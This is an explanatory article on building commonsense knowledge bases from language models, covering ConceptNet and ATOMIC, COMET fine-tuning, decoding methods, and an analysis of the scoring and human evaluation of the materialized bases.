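# Extracting commonsense knowledge bases from language models

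## What a commonsense knowledge base is, and why draw one from a model

A commonsense knowledge base is a collection of statements about everyday things, events and people, such as that umbrellas keep off rain, that shoes protect feet, or that someone on the way to the mall probably wants to buy something. AI researchers have tried to compile these collections for decades, because programs that handle language or plan actions need this knowledge and people seldom write it down. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have learned a great deal of it from text, but they store it in billions of numbers that nobody can read. Extracting a knowledge base from a model means getting it to output this knowledge as many short statements, then storing them so that people and programs can search and count them.

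### The assertion format

An assertion, also called a triple, has three parts: a subject, a relation and an object. A typical assertion about a thing is (shoes, UsedFor, protect feet). It comes from ConceptNet, a public knowledge base, which credits it to fifteen volunteers. The relation comes from a fixed list of labels, while the subject and object can be any ordinary word or phrase. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes the knowledge base as a graph in which labelled edges connect words and phrases.

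Events need other relations, and *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) proposed nine if-then relations and collected 877,000 short descriptions under them. *COMET* (Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) reproduces one of these assertions, (PersonX goes to the mall, xIntent, to buy clothes). PersonX stands for whoever does the action, and the x in xIntent means that the object describes that person. Relations that start with an o describe the other people involved. The nine relations separate causes from effects, voluntary from involuntary events, and actions from mental states, so for a trip to the store the knowledge base can record that X needs to drive there and that others will be fed.

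Encyclopedic knowledge fits the same format. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example (Nelson Mandela, award, Nobel Peace Prize). Mandela is a named entity, meaning a single identifiable individual, and the assertion is simply true or false. A commonsense assertion such as (elephant, AtLocation, Africa) is true to a degree, which researchers call its typicality. Many elephants live in Asia or in zoos, but the assertion is still reasonable for elephants in general. Commonsense knowledge also has no natural list of subjects to work through, since "take a nap" is as good a subject as "elephant". Because the largest recent extractions from language models cover named entities, their results apply only partly to commonsense knowledge.

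### Experts, crowds and text

Experts built the first commonsense knowledge bases. In the Cyc project, they wrote the knowledge down by hand, which is slow and can lead to odd errors. Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, recalled that the system once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people in its knowledge base from that period were.

Collecting knowledge from crowds is faster. ConceptNet draws on volunteers and on online games that collect knowledge as people play, as well as some expert sources. ATOMIC was also crowdsourced. ConceptNet 5.7 contains 21 million assertions, but much of that is dictionary knowledge in many languages. When Nguyen and Razniewski (2021), in *Materialized Knowledge Bases from Commonsense Transformers*, kept only the English assertions under thirteen everyday relations such as AtLocation and UsedFor, they had 207,210 left.

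The third route is to extract assertions from text automatically. Ascent++, which was extracted from web pages and then cleaned and ranked, has about two million English assertions for the same thirteen relations, roughly ten times as many. Some are strange, such as (explorer, CapableOf, take a pair of running shoes), with "out of his backpack" as the location. The software had found the phrase three times, presumably in retellings of the old joke about two explorers and a lion. The entry has a typicality score of only 0.25, so it ranks low, but it shows the kind of material that text contains.

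Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, gave the underlying problem its name. Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They counted phrases in a Google collection drawn from about a trillion words of web text, and compared the counts with what everyone knows:

| What people write about | Mentions | What they write about less | Mentions |
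| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| someone's eyes | 18,455,030 | someone's spleen | 47,216 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 | breathed | 725,034 |
| was late | 368,922 | was on time | 23,997 |
| plane crashes | 603,933 | motorcycle crashes | 269,158 |

The last row can be compared with real-world figures. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed 101,474 times and planes 83 times.

Gordon and Van Durme explain this using the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People rarely mention that a pencil is yellow or that a man has two legs, but they do mention a blue pencil or a man with one leg, so a program that takes frequency in text as a guide to the world will learn about the exceptions. In an earlier evaluation of 480 statements that a program had drawn from text, judges preferred statements found at least twice to those found once,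 but further mentions didn't improve the ratings. Some knowledge, such as that a solid object can't be in two places at once, is hardly ever stated.

Commonsense knowledge leaves traces in text even when it isn't stated. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Software that collects only explicit statements misses most of this knowledge. A system that learns from every word might pick it up, which is one reason to consider language models as a source.

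### What a language model holds, and in what form

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next in a text. Repeating this step produces whole sentences. The calculation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers that start out random. In pretraining, developers run the model on huge amounts of general text and, after each prediction, adjust the weights slightly to make the correct next word more probable. Nobody enters any facts, but a model that reliably continues "she opened her umbrella because it had started to" with "rain" has stored some connection between umbrellas and rain, in whatever form.

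Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower set of examples. Developers use it to turn a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions. It can also teach a model the assertion format. A model trained on many assertions like "elephant, AtLocation, Africa" learns to complete new ones, so one can then give it "wombat, AtLocation" to ask where wombats live. COMET, the first widely used method of this kind, is based on this idea.

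None of this removes reporting bias. A model learns from the same text, which overrepresents events such as murders, and what it learns from presuppositions may or may not make up for that.

A model's knowledge is also hard to survey because of how it is stored. The weights contain no entry for umbrellas, and there is no list to read or index to search, so a researcher can only ask the model one question at a time. Asking the model to describe its own knowledge doesn't produce a reliable list either. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knows. It answered that it doesn't "know" any, but also spoke of "millions to billions". They then counted the people in GPTKB v1.5, a base of about 100 million assertions on named entities that an earlier project had extracted from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and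 got 1,200,692. ChatGPT also said that it knows more men than women and more about Chinese entities than Canadian ones, but the base has 1.16 women for every man and over three times as many Canadian entities as Chinese ones.

I would not lean on the exact ratios, but the comparison holds up in outline.

The base records a gender for only about a fifth of its people, and it lists some entities twice under different names. Despite these flaws, a stored base is useful because anyone can count its entries, rank them, search them for a word, or join assertions together (for example, to find things that have a part made of metal), and can run the same query again next year.

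### The case for extraction as inspection

Researchers usually measure what a model knows with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Hu and colleagues object that benchmarks suffer from availability bias, a term the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used for people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Benchmark designers write questions about what comes to their minds, so a high score doesn't show broad knowledge, and a model may know a great deal about subjects that no designer thought of. When Hu and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, state facts freely about named entities, it produced 84,000 assertions about art styles and 24,000 about people's hobbies, two relations that had no counterpart in Wikidata, the large volunteer-built database.

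*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) contrasts a benchmark question, such as "What is the birth date of M.L. King?", with an open prompt that tells the model to state everything it knows about King. The open prompt can turn up errors that a test author probably wouldn't think to ask about. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) reports one in a knowledge base on San Francisco drawn from the model GPT-6-Luna. The model places two wings near the base of the Transamerica Pyramid, a well-known skyscraper, when they are near its top.

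There are also examples from commonsense knowledge, though fewer. In one of the bases that Nguyen and Razniewski generated with a fine-tuned model, "sock drawer" is the third most common location for things, with 1,771 assertions. It ranks 190th in ConceptNet, the source of the model's fine-tuning examples. No single question about where socks or batteries are would have revealed this, because each answer looks harmless until the answers are counted together.

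Extraction reduces availability bias but does not eliminate it, because the wording and language of even an open prompt affect what comes out. Giordano and colleagues extracted 63,900 facts about San Francisco from the model Gemma 4 26B in Spanish and 51,200 in English. They treat any extracted base as a lower bound on what the model holds. The experimenter's choices probably matter more for common sense, since a method that offers the model only nine or thirteen relations will find nothing outside them.

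The fullest statement of the programme is *Epistemic Twins* (2026), a position paper by Simon Razniewski and colleagues. An epistemic twin is a large approximation of a model's knowledge in symbols that people can read. The paper contrasts this with two established ways of studying models: benchmarks and mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's outputs back to particular weights. It argues that both depend on the experimenter's hypotheses, because "one must know what to look for to find it". With a twin, researchers could look first and form hypotheses afterwards. According to Giordano and colleagues, Razniewski's group also argues that twins should eventually ship with models as a standard aid to auditing, much like model cards, the short documents that describe a model's intended use and test results.

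The criticism of interpretability seems fair, but the two methods are suited to different questions. A twin can show that a model puts an implausible number of things in sock drawers, but not which computation is responsible. It also consists entirely of what the model wrote when prompted, which may differ from what the model relies on elsewhere. The proposal concerns factual knowledge, and the large-scale work that has carried it out deals with named entities. Nobody has yet built a commonsense twin of comparable size from a recent model.

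### Truth and faithfulness

People extract knowledge bases from language models for two reasons: to get a usable knowledge base, and to make the model's knowledge easier to scrutinize. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), which presents a base of 38.4 million assertions about named entities, gives both reasons, but the two aims soon diverge.

Someone building a question-answering system wants true assertions and has no reason to care where they came from. They would delete the line about the Transamerica Pyramid as an error, but it is a finding for someone inspecting the model to learn what it holds. Conversely, if the fine-tuning examples include (wombat, AtLocation, Australia) and the model repeats it, the builder gets a true assertion, but the inspector may have learned only what was in the examples.

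Truth is agreement between the assertions and the world, while faithfulness is agreement between the assertions and what the model holds, right or wrong. A base can have either without the other, and a step that improves one can damage the other. For example, many projects use a critic, a separate classifier that rejects assertions it scores as wrong. This is sensible for users who want facts, but it removes the mistakes that someone inspecting the model wants to find. Giordano and colleagues deliberately keep false statements in their tool so that users can inspect them. Hu and colleagues remark that what they extracted could equally be called a "belief base", since it contains false and contradictory statements.

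Truth is much easier to measure than faithfulness. Giordano and Razniewski collect Wikipedia articles and web pages about each entity, then calculate what share of the model's assertions these texts support and what share of the facts in the texts the model stated. Faithfulness has no such reference text. Ghosh and colleagues put the accuracy of the knowledge base drawn from GPT-4.1 at 75 percent, so someone using it for facts should expect one assertion in four to be wrong. Someone inspecting the model can't tell from this figure whether those errors are settled in the model or were made up on the spot. The model may well have made them up, because the standard prompt in this line of work says that a very popular subject may have 50 to 100 facts or more, and a model can fill a long list with guesses. Finding out requires questioning the model again in other ways or examining its internal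 state, and even then philosophers disagree about what would count as a belief.

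## Training a model to complete assertions: COMET

A language model that has only been pretrained is bad at completing assertions. Given "take a nap causes", it might describe a sleep study or start a new sentence. To address this, Bosselut and colleagues in 2019 fine-tuned GPT, which OpenAI had released in 2018, on assertions from ATOMIC and ConceptNet. They named the result COMET, for Commonsense Transformers. A transformer is the type of neural network used in GPT and nearly all later language models.

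### From seed to training example

Each seed assertion becomes one line of text, with the subject first, then the relation, then the object. Software splits the line into tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. Subjects vary in length, so Bosselut and colleagues added blank tokens after each one to keep the parts aligned across examples.

The weights start at the values GPT had after pretraining. For each line, the model takes in the subject and relation and calculates how probable the correct object is, one token at a time. Training then adjusts the weights as pretraining does, but only to make the object more probable. The number that it pushes down is the loss:

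L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with the sum running over the tokens of the object only

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and P is the probability the model gives it based on all the tokens before it. The logarithm of 1 is zero, and the logarithm of a probability becomes more negative as the probability falls, so the minus sign makes the loss zero when the model is certain of the right object and larger as the object becomes less probable.

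Take the ConceptNet assertion (take a nap, Causes, have energy), and treat each word as one token. The probabilities below are invented.

| Object token | Probability before training | −log | Probability after training | −log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| have | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| energy | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Loss | | 4.61 | | 1.61 |

The figure for "energy" is its probability after "have", because during training the model always gets the correct earlier tokens. Multiplying the figures in each column gives the probability of the whole object, which rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5.

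The subject "take a nap" and the relation "causes" don't contribute to the training loss. COMET therefore learns to answer questions about a given subject but isn't trained to choose subjects worth asking about, so the user has to supply them.

Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In the invented example, perplexity falls from 10 to about 2.2. On assertions held back from training, COMET's perplexity was 11.1 for ATOMIC and 4.3 for ConceptNet. Much of that gap probably comes from the data, since an ATOMIC assertion about what a person leaving the mall wants has more plausible completions than a ConceptNet assertion about what a mango is.

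### The seeds and the relation labels

ATOMIC supplied 710,000 assertions for training, 80,000 for tuning and 87,000 for testing. None of the test events appears in the training set. For ConceptNet, Bosselut and colleagues used a training set of 100,000 assertions covering 34 relations. The model processed 64 assertions at a time, for up to 50,000 rounds on ATOMIC and 100,000 on ConceptNet. That is at most four or five passes through the ATOMIC training set and 64 through the ConceptNet one, so the ConceptNet version had far more opportunity to memorize its training data.

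COMET would have worked with fewer seed examples. When it was trained on a tenth of the ATOMIC training set, its perplexity rose only from 11.1 to 13.7. With a hundredth, perplexity rose to 23.8 and the answers were clearly worse.

A label such as xIntent is not an English word, so the model starts without a representation of its meaning. For ATOMIC, Bosselut and colleagues added a new token for each relation, gave it random starting values and adjusted them during training. For ConceptNet, they spelled the relation out in words, so that IsA became "is a". They also trained a ConceptNet version with special tokens for comparison, and human raters accepted 92.1 percent of its answers, against 91.7 percent for the version with words.

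That is no real difference, though Bosselut and colleagues give one example that favours words. The only relevant training assertion about doves was that they can fly. Asked to complete what a dove is a symbol of, the version with words produced "purity", while the version with special tokens produced "submarine".

Describing relations in words helps more when seeds are scarce, because with 100,000 seeds a model can learn what a new symbol means. In *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models*, Da, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) turned each relation into a sentence pattern, such as "You are likely to find a … in a …", and found that a model then learned the task much faster from a handful of examples.

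### What human raters accepted

Bosselut and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to evaluate COMET's answers. They picked 100 ATOMIC test events at random and combined each with all nine relations, which made 900 questions. COMET gave one answer to each, and five workers judged whether each completed assertion was valid. Of the 4,500 judgements, 77.5 percent were favourable, compared with 86.2 percent for human-written ATOMIC assertions.

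The gap between COMET and people varied widely by relation. COMET scored 92.2 percent on how PersonX feels afterwards, against 95.2 for people, and was slightly ahead on what PersonX needs to do beforehand, with 85.6 against 82.0. But it scored 53.0 percent against 83.9 on the effects of an event on PersonX, and 61.2 against 84.6 on the effects on others. COMET did about as well as people on motives and wants, and nearly all of its shortfall was in what happens next and how it affects others.

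The examples that Bosselut and colleagues picked at random from the new assertions give a fair idea of what workers were judging. It counts as plausible that someone who makes crafts "gets dirty" and that someone who murders Y's wife wants "to hide the body", but not that someone who turns their phone "gets a text". Because the test is plausibility, a high score doesn't mean that the assertions are typical of their subjects, or that anyone would think to mention them.

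On ConceptNet, COMET answered 1,200 questions, and 91.7 percent of the workers' judgements were favourable. This score is higher, but the questions were easier. The test set consists of the 1,200 ConceptNet assertions with the highest confidence scores, and many of them are simple classifications. Bosselut and colleagues also give no score for human-written ConceptNet assertions, so COMET's score can't be compared with a human one.

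### Greedy decoding, beam search and sampling

All the scores so far are for one answer per question. A knowledge base needs more than one, because an umbrella has several uses and a trip to the mall has several possible motives. Getting several answers from a model depends on decoding, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It gives only one answer, and it can miss a more probable answer that starts with a less probable word. Suppose that after "take a nap, causes" the model gives "feel" a probability of 0.5 and "have" 0.4. After "feel" the most probable next word is "better", at 0.3, and after "have" it is "energy", at 0.6. Greedy decoding picks "feel better", which has an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and misses "have energy", which has 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

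Beam search avoids this by keeping several unfinished answers at once. With a beam of two, it keeps both "feel" and "have", extends each, and again keeps the two best, so "have energy" ranks first. An answer's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Every extra token lowers that sum, which favours short answers, so many systems divide the sum by a measure of length, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. A beam of ten returns ten different answers, with the most probable first.

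Sampling picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Top-10 sampling limits the choice to the ten most probable tokens at each step. It gives more varied answers, but an unlikely token can spoil the rest of the answer.

Bosselut and colleagues had workers rate the output of all three methods on the same ATOMIC questions. The last two columns below show the average ratings for the six relations that describe PersonX and the three that describe other people.

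| Method | Answers per question | Accepted, all relations (%) | Relations about PersonX (%) | Relations about others (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 70.3 |
| Beam search, 2 beams | 2 | 63.3 | 70.7 | 48.5 |
| Beam search, 5 beams | 5 | 57.6 | 65.6 | 41.5 |
| Beam search, 10 beams | 10 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 37.1 |
| Top-5 sampling | 5 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| Top-10 sampling | 10 | 43.6 | 50.4 | 30.0 |

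The score falls by 21 points when beam search produces ten answers instead of one. According to a footnote in the paper, this is partly because many events affect only PersonX, so the right answer to a question about other people is "none". The ten answers in a beam all differ, so "none" can appear only once, and the other nine are wrong even if they sound sensible.

The scores for different relations suggest how much this matters. The score falls by 33 points for relations about others and by 15 for relations about PersonX. Increasing the number of beams from five to ten does not lower the PersonX score.

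The rating task may explain some of the rest. Workers judged each greedy answer on its own, but they saw beam and sampling answers as a list and ticked the valid ones. Someone hurrying through a list will probably leave some valid answers unticked. Bosselut and colleagues did not test for this.

A lower acceptance rate can still be worthwhile for someone building a knowledge base if it comes with more acceptable answers. Ten beams at 56.5 percent yield between five and six acceptable answers per question on average, while greedy decoding yields fewer than one. But these answers may not all be separate pieces of knowledge. *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models* (2019) points out that beam search tends to return near-copies that differ only in punctuation or word endings.

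Bosselut and colleagues suggested having people check COMET's output. Arabshahi, Lee and colleagues (2021) built an assistant that asks its users to do this, described in *Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules*. One user asked it for a reminder to bring an umbrella in bad weather "because I want to stay warm". The assistant chained COMET's answers and offered five explanations of how an umbrella keeps someone warm, including "Because it rains" and "Because the umbrella gets wet". The user picked "Because I stay dry".

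### A larger seed and a comparison with GPT-3

In *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with newer models and a much broader set of seeds. Their knowledge base, ATOMIC 2020, has 1.33 million assertions and 23 relations. Nine relations come from the original ATOMIC, seven describe physical things and seven connect events. ATOMIC 2020 includes most of ATOMIC and 172,000 of ConceptNet's 3.4 million English assertions.

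The two largest additions came from crowd workers. ObjectUse, with 166,000 assertions, records what things are for, including unusual uses such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat. HinderedBy, with 107,000, records what could prevent something. For example, an allergy might stop PersonX from adopting a cat. The instructions for HinderedBy ruled out death as an answer, since it would prevent everything. Other relations are much smaller, such as Causes, which has only 376 assertions.

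Hwang and colleagues used these seeds to fine-tune GPT2-XL, a larger successor to GPT, and BART, a smaller model from Facebook. They compared both with GPT2-XL without fine-tuning and with GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, which was prompted with five example assertions for each relation. Each model answered the same 5,000 questions about subjects absent from the training seeds. Three workers rated each answer on a four-point scale, and an answer counted as accepted if most of them considered it at least sometimes or likely true.

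| Model | Parameters | Assertions it learned from | Accepted (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | none | 36.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | five per relation, in the prompt | 73.0 |
| COMET from GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | 1.08 million, by fine-tuning | 72.5 |
| COMET from BART | 0.4 billion | 1.08 million, by fine-tuning | 84.5 |

Fine-tuned BART beat GPT-3 by nearly twelve points with over 400 times fewer parameters. This was the paper's main result, and in 2020 it was a good argument for fine-tuning. But the lead depends on the choice of base model. The same training only brought GPT2-XL level with GPT-3, so the much larger GPT-3 did as well with five examples in its prompt as GPT2-XL did after training on a million seeds.

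These scores can't be compared with the 2019 ones because the rating scheme changed. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the original ATOMIC, and it scored 64.1 percent. The smaller GPT had scored 77.5 percent, but with different raters answering a different question.

### What the seeds are for

Hwang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a million assertions teaches a model less about the world than about how to express the everyday knowledge it has already picked up from text. They call this learning an interface. They argue that because none of the subjects in the test questions appears in the training seeds, whatever knowledge the model has of them must come from pretraining.

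"COMET-ATOMIC 2020" argues that a seed collection should concentrate on knowledge that models can't readily state already, so it leaves out ConceptNet's synonyms and most of its classifications. Its strongest example is the relation HinderedBy, for which raters found only 1.3 percent of the untuned GPT2-XL's answers plausible, but 85 percent of those from the fine-tuned BART.

A seed collection should also cover many relations, and it has to be accurate. Hwang and colleagues tested the effect of accuracy with TransOMCS, a collection that software extracted from web text. Raters accepted only 41.7 percent of its assertions. BART fine-tuned on more than five million TransOMCS assertions scored 23.8 percent on questions from the same collection, while GPT2-XL scored 28.7 percent without fine-tuning.

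Da and colleagues fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 on three assertions per relation, 69 in all, and raters accepted 75.7 percent of its answers. Training on the full set raised this to 86.4 percent. A model can't learn much about the world from 69 assertions, so T5 must have had most of the knowledge it needed before fine-tuning, as the interface view holds.

Still, an accepted answer isn't always evidence of knowledge about the subject. In one example from Da and colleagues, the model gives "PersonX doesn't have time" as an obstacle to taking a pet to the vet. Raters reasonably accepted this, but it would fit almost any errand. Testing on unseen subjects prevents the model from copying whole assertions from the seeds, but it can still give stock answers that suit the relation whatever the subject is. Such answers may explain part of the large gain on HinderedBy.

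### How much of this is still in use

These models are very old by the standards of 2026. GPT dates from 2018, GPT2-XL and BART from 2019, and GPT-3 from 2020. None of them was trained to follow instructions, the training that makes it easy to ask a current model for a list of assertions. The comparison with GPT-3 therefore applies only to the models of 2020, and gives no reason to expect a small fine-tuned model to beat a large current one.

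The method continued for a few years, with seeds written by language models. In *NovaCOMET*, West, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI models to write about two million training examples for roughly $400, compared with their estimate of about $40,000 for ATOMIC 2020. They also dropped the fixed list of relations, so users can ask any question in ordinary words, and trained the model to fill in any missing part of an assertion, including the subject. In *CANDLE*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) similarly used ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA-2 to write additional assertions for COMET-style training.

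Seeds like these are easy to produce and may be good enough for building a useful generator. But they make it harder to inspect a model, because an answer may now reflect either the model's pretraining or the ChatGPT output it was fine-tuned on.

Researchers now generally get commonsense assertions from large recent models by prompting them, without further training. *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models* (2025) describes prompting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with definitions of ATOMIC's relations. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, prompted GPT-4o for ATOMIC-style assertions about daily life in five countries and kept 37,363 in English. Native speakers judged from 81 percent (for Indonesia) to 97 percent (for England) of a sample correct. COMET's 84.5 percent came from different raters judging different questions, so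 these results don't show that prompting is better, but they do show that a model can reach this range without a million seed assertions.

The old COMET models are still used as ready-made components. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) uses the 2020 BART version to guess what the people in a conversation feel and want, and *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (2025) uses the probabilities COMET gives to candidate answers as a baseline for judging plausibility. *MMCOMET* (2026) reuses the seed collection, adding pictures to ATOMIC 2020. Despite its name, it is a collection where other programs can look up assertions, not a new generator.

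## Running COMET over ten thousand subjects and querying the result

A COMET model answers one question at a time, about a subject that the user supplies. For two years after its release, the closest thing to a public knowledge base made with it was a web page from the Allen Institute for AI. It showed the model's five best answers about a single subject, without scores, so nobody could count or compare answers across subjects. In 2021, Nguyen and Razniewski used materialization, which means running a model over many subjects and storing all its output. They published four knowledge bases, each with about a million assertions, and presented them at a workshop in Dublin in May 2022. The models are now very old, but the study is still a good worked example because it covers every step from seeds to queries and shows what goes wrong at each one.

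### Building the four bases

Nguyen and Razniewski fine-tuned GPT2-XL and BART on each of two seed sets: 207,210 everyday assertions from ConceptNet and two million from Ascent++. Both sets consist mainly of general statements, such as "lions can roar".

They took their subjects from ConceptNet, keeping every one with at least two assertions under the thirteen relations, which gave 10,926. Each model then completed every combination of subject and relation, and they kept the ten best answers:

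10,926 subjects × 13 relations = 142,038 questions

142,038 questions × 10 answers = 1,420,380 assertions

This design has two side effects. First, the models generate ten answers to every question, even one with no sensible answer, such as what a war desires. Second, for the models trained on ConceptNet, the training data already included at least two assertions about every subject. Some of their output must therefore repeat those assertions, but Nguyen and Razniewski don't count how much.

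They used beam search with ten beams and no sampling, so the same question always gets the same ten answers. They also turned on early stopping. According to Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.generation_utils*, part of the software library they used, this setting ends the search as soon as ten finished answers exist. The search then drops any longer answer still in progress, even if it would have scored better, which probably favours short objects.

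The last step was to remove duplicates, and here the two models differed.

| Model and seeds | Assertions kept | Duplicates removed | Different answers per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART, ConceptNet | 1,420,380 | 0 | 10.0 |
| BART, Ascent++ | 1,420,380 | 0 | 10.0 |
| GPT2-XL, Ascent++ | 1,271,295 | 149,085 | 9.0 |
| GPT2-XL, ConceptNet | 976,296 | 444,084 | 6.9 |

Each model answered each question once, so the duplicates must occur within single lists of ten. Beam search never returns the same sequence of tokens twice, but different sequences can produce the same text. The model might build a word from different fragments, or add a space or extra tokens that the software later strips out.

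Nguyen and Razniewski don't explain why this happened only with GPT2-XL. One plausible but untested cause is that the two models end an answer differently. BART generates the answer as a separate text with its own end, whereas GPT2-XL continues the input line and has to learn from the seeds where an object stops. If several beams reach "library" and then continue differently, cutting off the extra text leaves several copies of "library". This would also fit the heavier losses with ConceptNet, which provided only a tenth as many training examples for GPT2-XL.

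### What the score measures

The library calculates a score for each assertion during beam search. In the knowledge base built from GPT2-XL and ConceptNet, (librarian, AtLocation, library) scores -0.048 and ranks 140th, while (elephant, CapableOf, climb tree) scores -0.839 and ranks 638,048th. This order is sensible, but the scores are easy to misread.

Nguyen and Razniewski describe the score as the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. If that were right, raising *e* to the score would give the probability of the answer. The answer that the librarian is in a library would have a probability of 0.95, and the answer that an elephant can "climb tree" would have a probability of 0.43.

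The ranks show that this can't be right. The probabilities of all the answers to one question add up to at most 1, so no more than two of them can be 0.43 or higher. With 142,038 questions, at most 284,076 assertions could score as high as the elephant one, but 638,047 rank above it.

The source code shows what happens instead. The library divides that sum by a measure of length:

score = (sum of log P over the answer's tokens) / (number of tokens)^α

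The exponent α is the length penalty, which defaults to 1. Nguyen and Razniewski don't list it among the settings they changed. With α = 1 the score is an average per token, and only α = 0 would leave the plain sum. The misunderstanding may come from the library's documentation, since Hugging Face's *Generation* describes a value of 1.0 as "no penalty".

GPT2-XL adds a further complication because the library used to count the prompt's tokens in the length, although their probabilities aren't part of the sum. Lightrun's *Unexpected sequences_scores in BeamSearchDecoderOnlyOutput* reproduces a 2021 bug report with a worked example using the small version of GPT-2. The prompt, "Today is a nice day", is five tokens, and the model adds three more with probabilities of 0.153, 0.171 and 0.129.

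| Calculation | Result | As a probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of the three log-probabilities | -5.70 | 0.0034 |
| Sum divided by 8 tokens (prompt and answer) | -0.71 | 0.49 |
| Sum divided by 3 tokens (answer only) | -1.90 | 0.15 |

The true probability of the continuation is 0.0034, but exponentiating the library's score gives 0.49. *Fix beam score calculation issue for decoder-only models* (Qiu, 2023) changed the code to count only the answer's tokens, but Nguyen and Razniewski had already built their knowledge bases by then.

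Converting one of the GPT2-XL scores to a probability requires first multiplying it by the total number of tokens. If each of the two assertions had eight tokens, counting the subject and relation (an invented figure), the probability of "library" would be e^(-0.384), or 0.68, and that of "climb tree" would be e^(-6.712), or about 0.001. The model assigns the elephant assertion a far lower probability than its score suggests.

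The old calculation can also raise an assertion in the overall ranking because its subject has a long name. An answer whose log-probabilities add up to -4 scores -0.67 if the whole sequence has six tokens, but -0.40 if it has ten. Comparing answers to the same question is safer, since the subject and relation are the same, though longer answers still get some advantage. GPT2-XL scores aren't comparable with BART scores, because BART's prompt is a separate text and was never counted in the length.

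In the forum thread *[Announcement] Generation*, João Gante, who helps maintain the library, calls such a score "kinda like a probability". The scores for all possible answers are not guaranteed to add up to 1.

Even a correctly calculated probability would only measure how likely the model is to continue a given subject and relation with exactly these tokens, not whether the assertion is true. A librarian has one obvious workplace, and nearly everyone uses the same word for it, so one answer gets most of the probability. An elephant can do hundreds of things, and people can phrase each one in several ways, so every answer, true or false, gets a small share. "Visit patients" and "see patients" mean the same thing, but they split the probability for what a doctor can do. A low score may therefore mean that the assertion is false, that the phrase is unusual, or that the question has many good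 answers.

### How raters and a reference set judged the bases

Because the score doesn't measure truth, Nguyen and Razniewski asked people to judge the assertions on typicality and saliency, instead of plausibility as in earlier COMET evaluations. Typicality is the degree to which an assertion is true of its subject in general, and saliency is the degree to which people would consider it relevant. For example, it is typical but hardly salient that an elephant has a liver, while its having a trunk is both typical and salient.

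To measure typicality, they drew 500 assertions at random from the 100 highest-ranked per subject in each base. For saliency, they drew 500 from the top ten per subject. Software turned each assertion into a readable sentence, and three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated it on a four-point scale or said they didn't know the concepts. The top two ratings counted as typical or salient, and each assertion took the majority label.

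The third measure, recall, is the share of a reference set of human statements that a base contains. The reference set was CSLB, 22,600 sentences in which people describe the properties of 638 concepts. Statements in a base rarely have the same wording as those written by people, so Nguyen and Razniewski compared sentences by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. They counted matches at three levels of similarity. The highest, 1.00, in effect requires the same sentence.

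The last column of the table gives the size of each base under the limit of 100 assertions per subject.

| Base | Typical (%) | Salient (%) | Recall at 0.96 (%) | Recall at 0.98 (%) | Recall at 1.00 (%) | Assertions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConceptNet itself | 93.6 | 80.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 164,291 |
| GPT2-XL, ConceptNet seeds | 66.6 | 63.8 | 9.0 | 7.3 | 3.8 | 967,343 |
| BART, ConceptNet seeds | 72.6 | 63.4 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1,092,600 |
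| Ascent++ itself | 78.4 | 62.8 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 4.6 | 202,026 |
| GPT2-XL, Ascent++ seeds | 57.2 | 37.2 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 1,091,662 |
| BART, Ascent++ seeds | 69.8 | 50.6 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1,092,600 |

With samples of 500, most of the typicality and saliency figures have a margin of error of about four points. The 21-point gap in typicality between ConceptNet and the better of the two models trained on it is far larger than that, but the difference in saliency between those two models is well within the margin.

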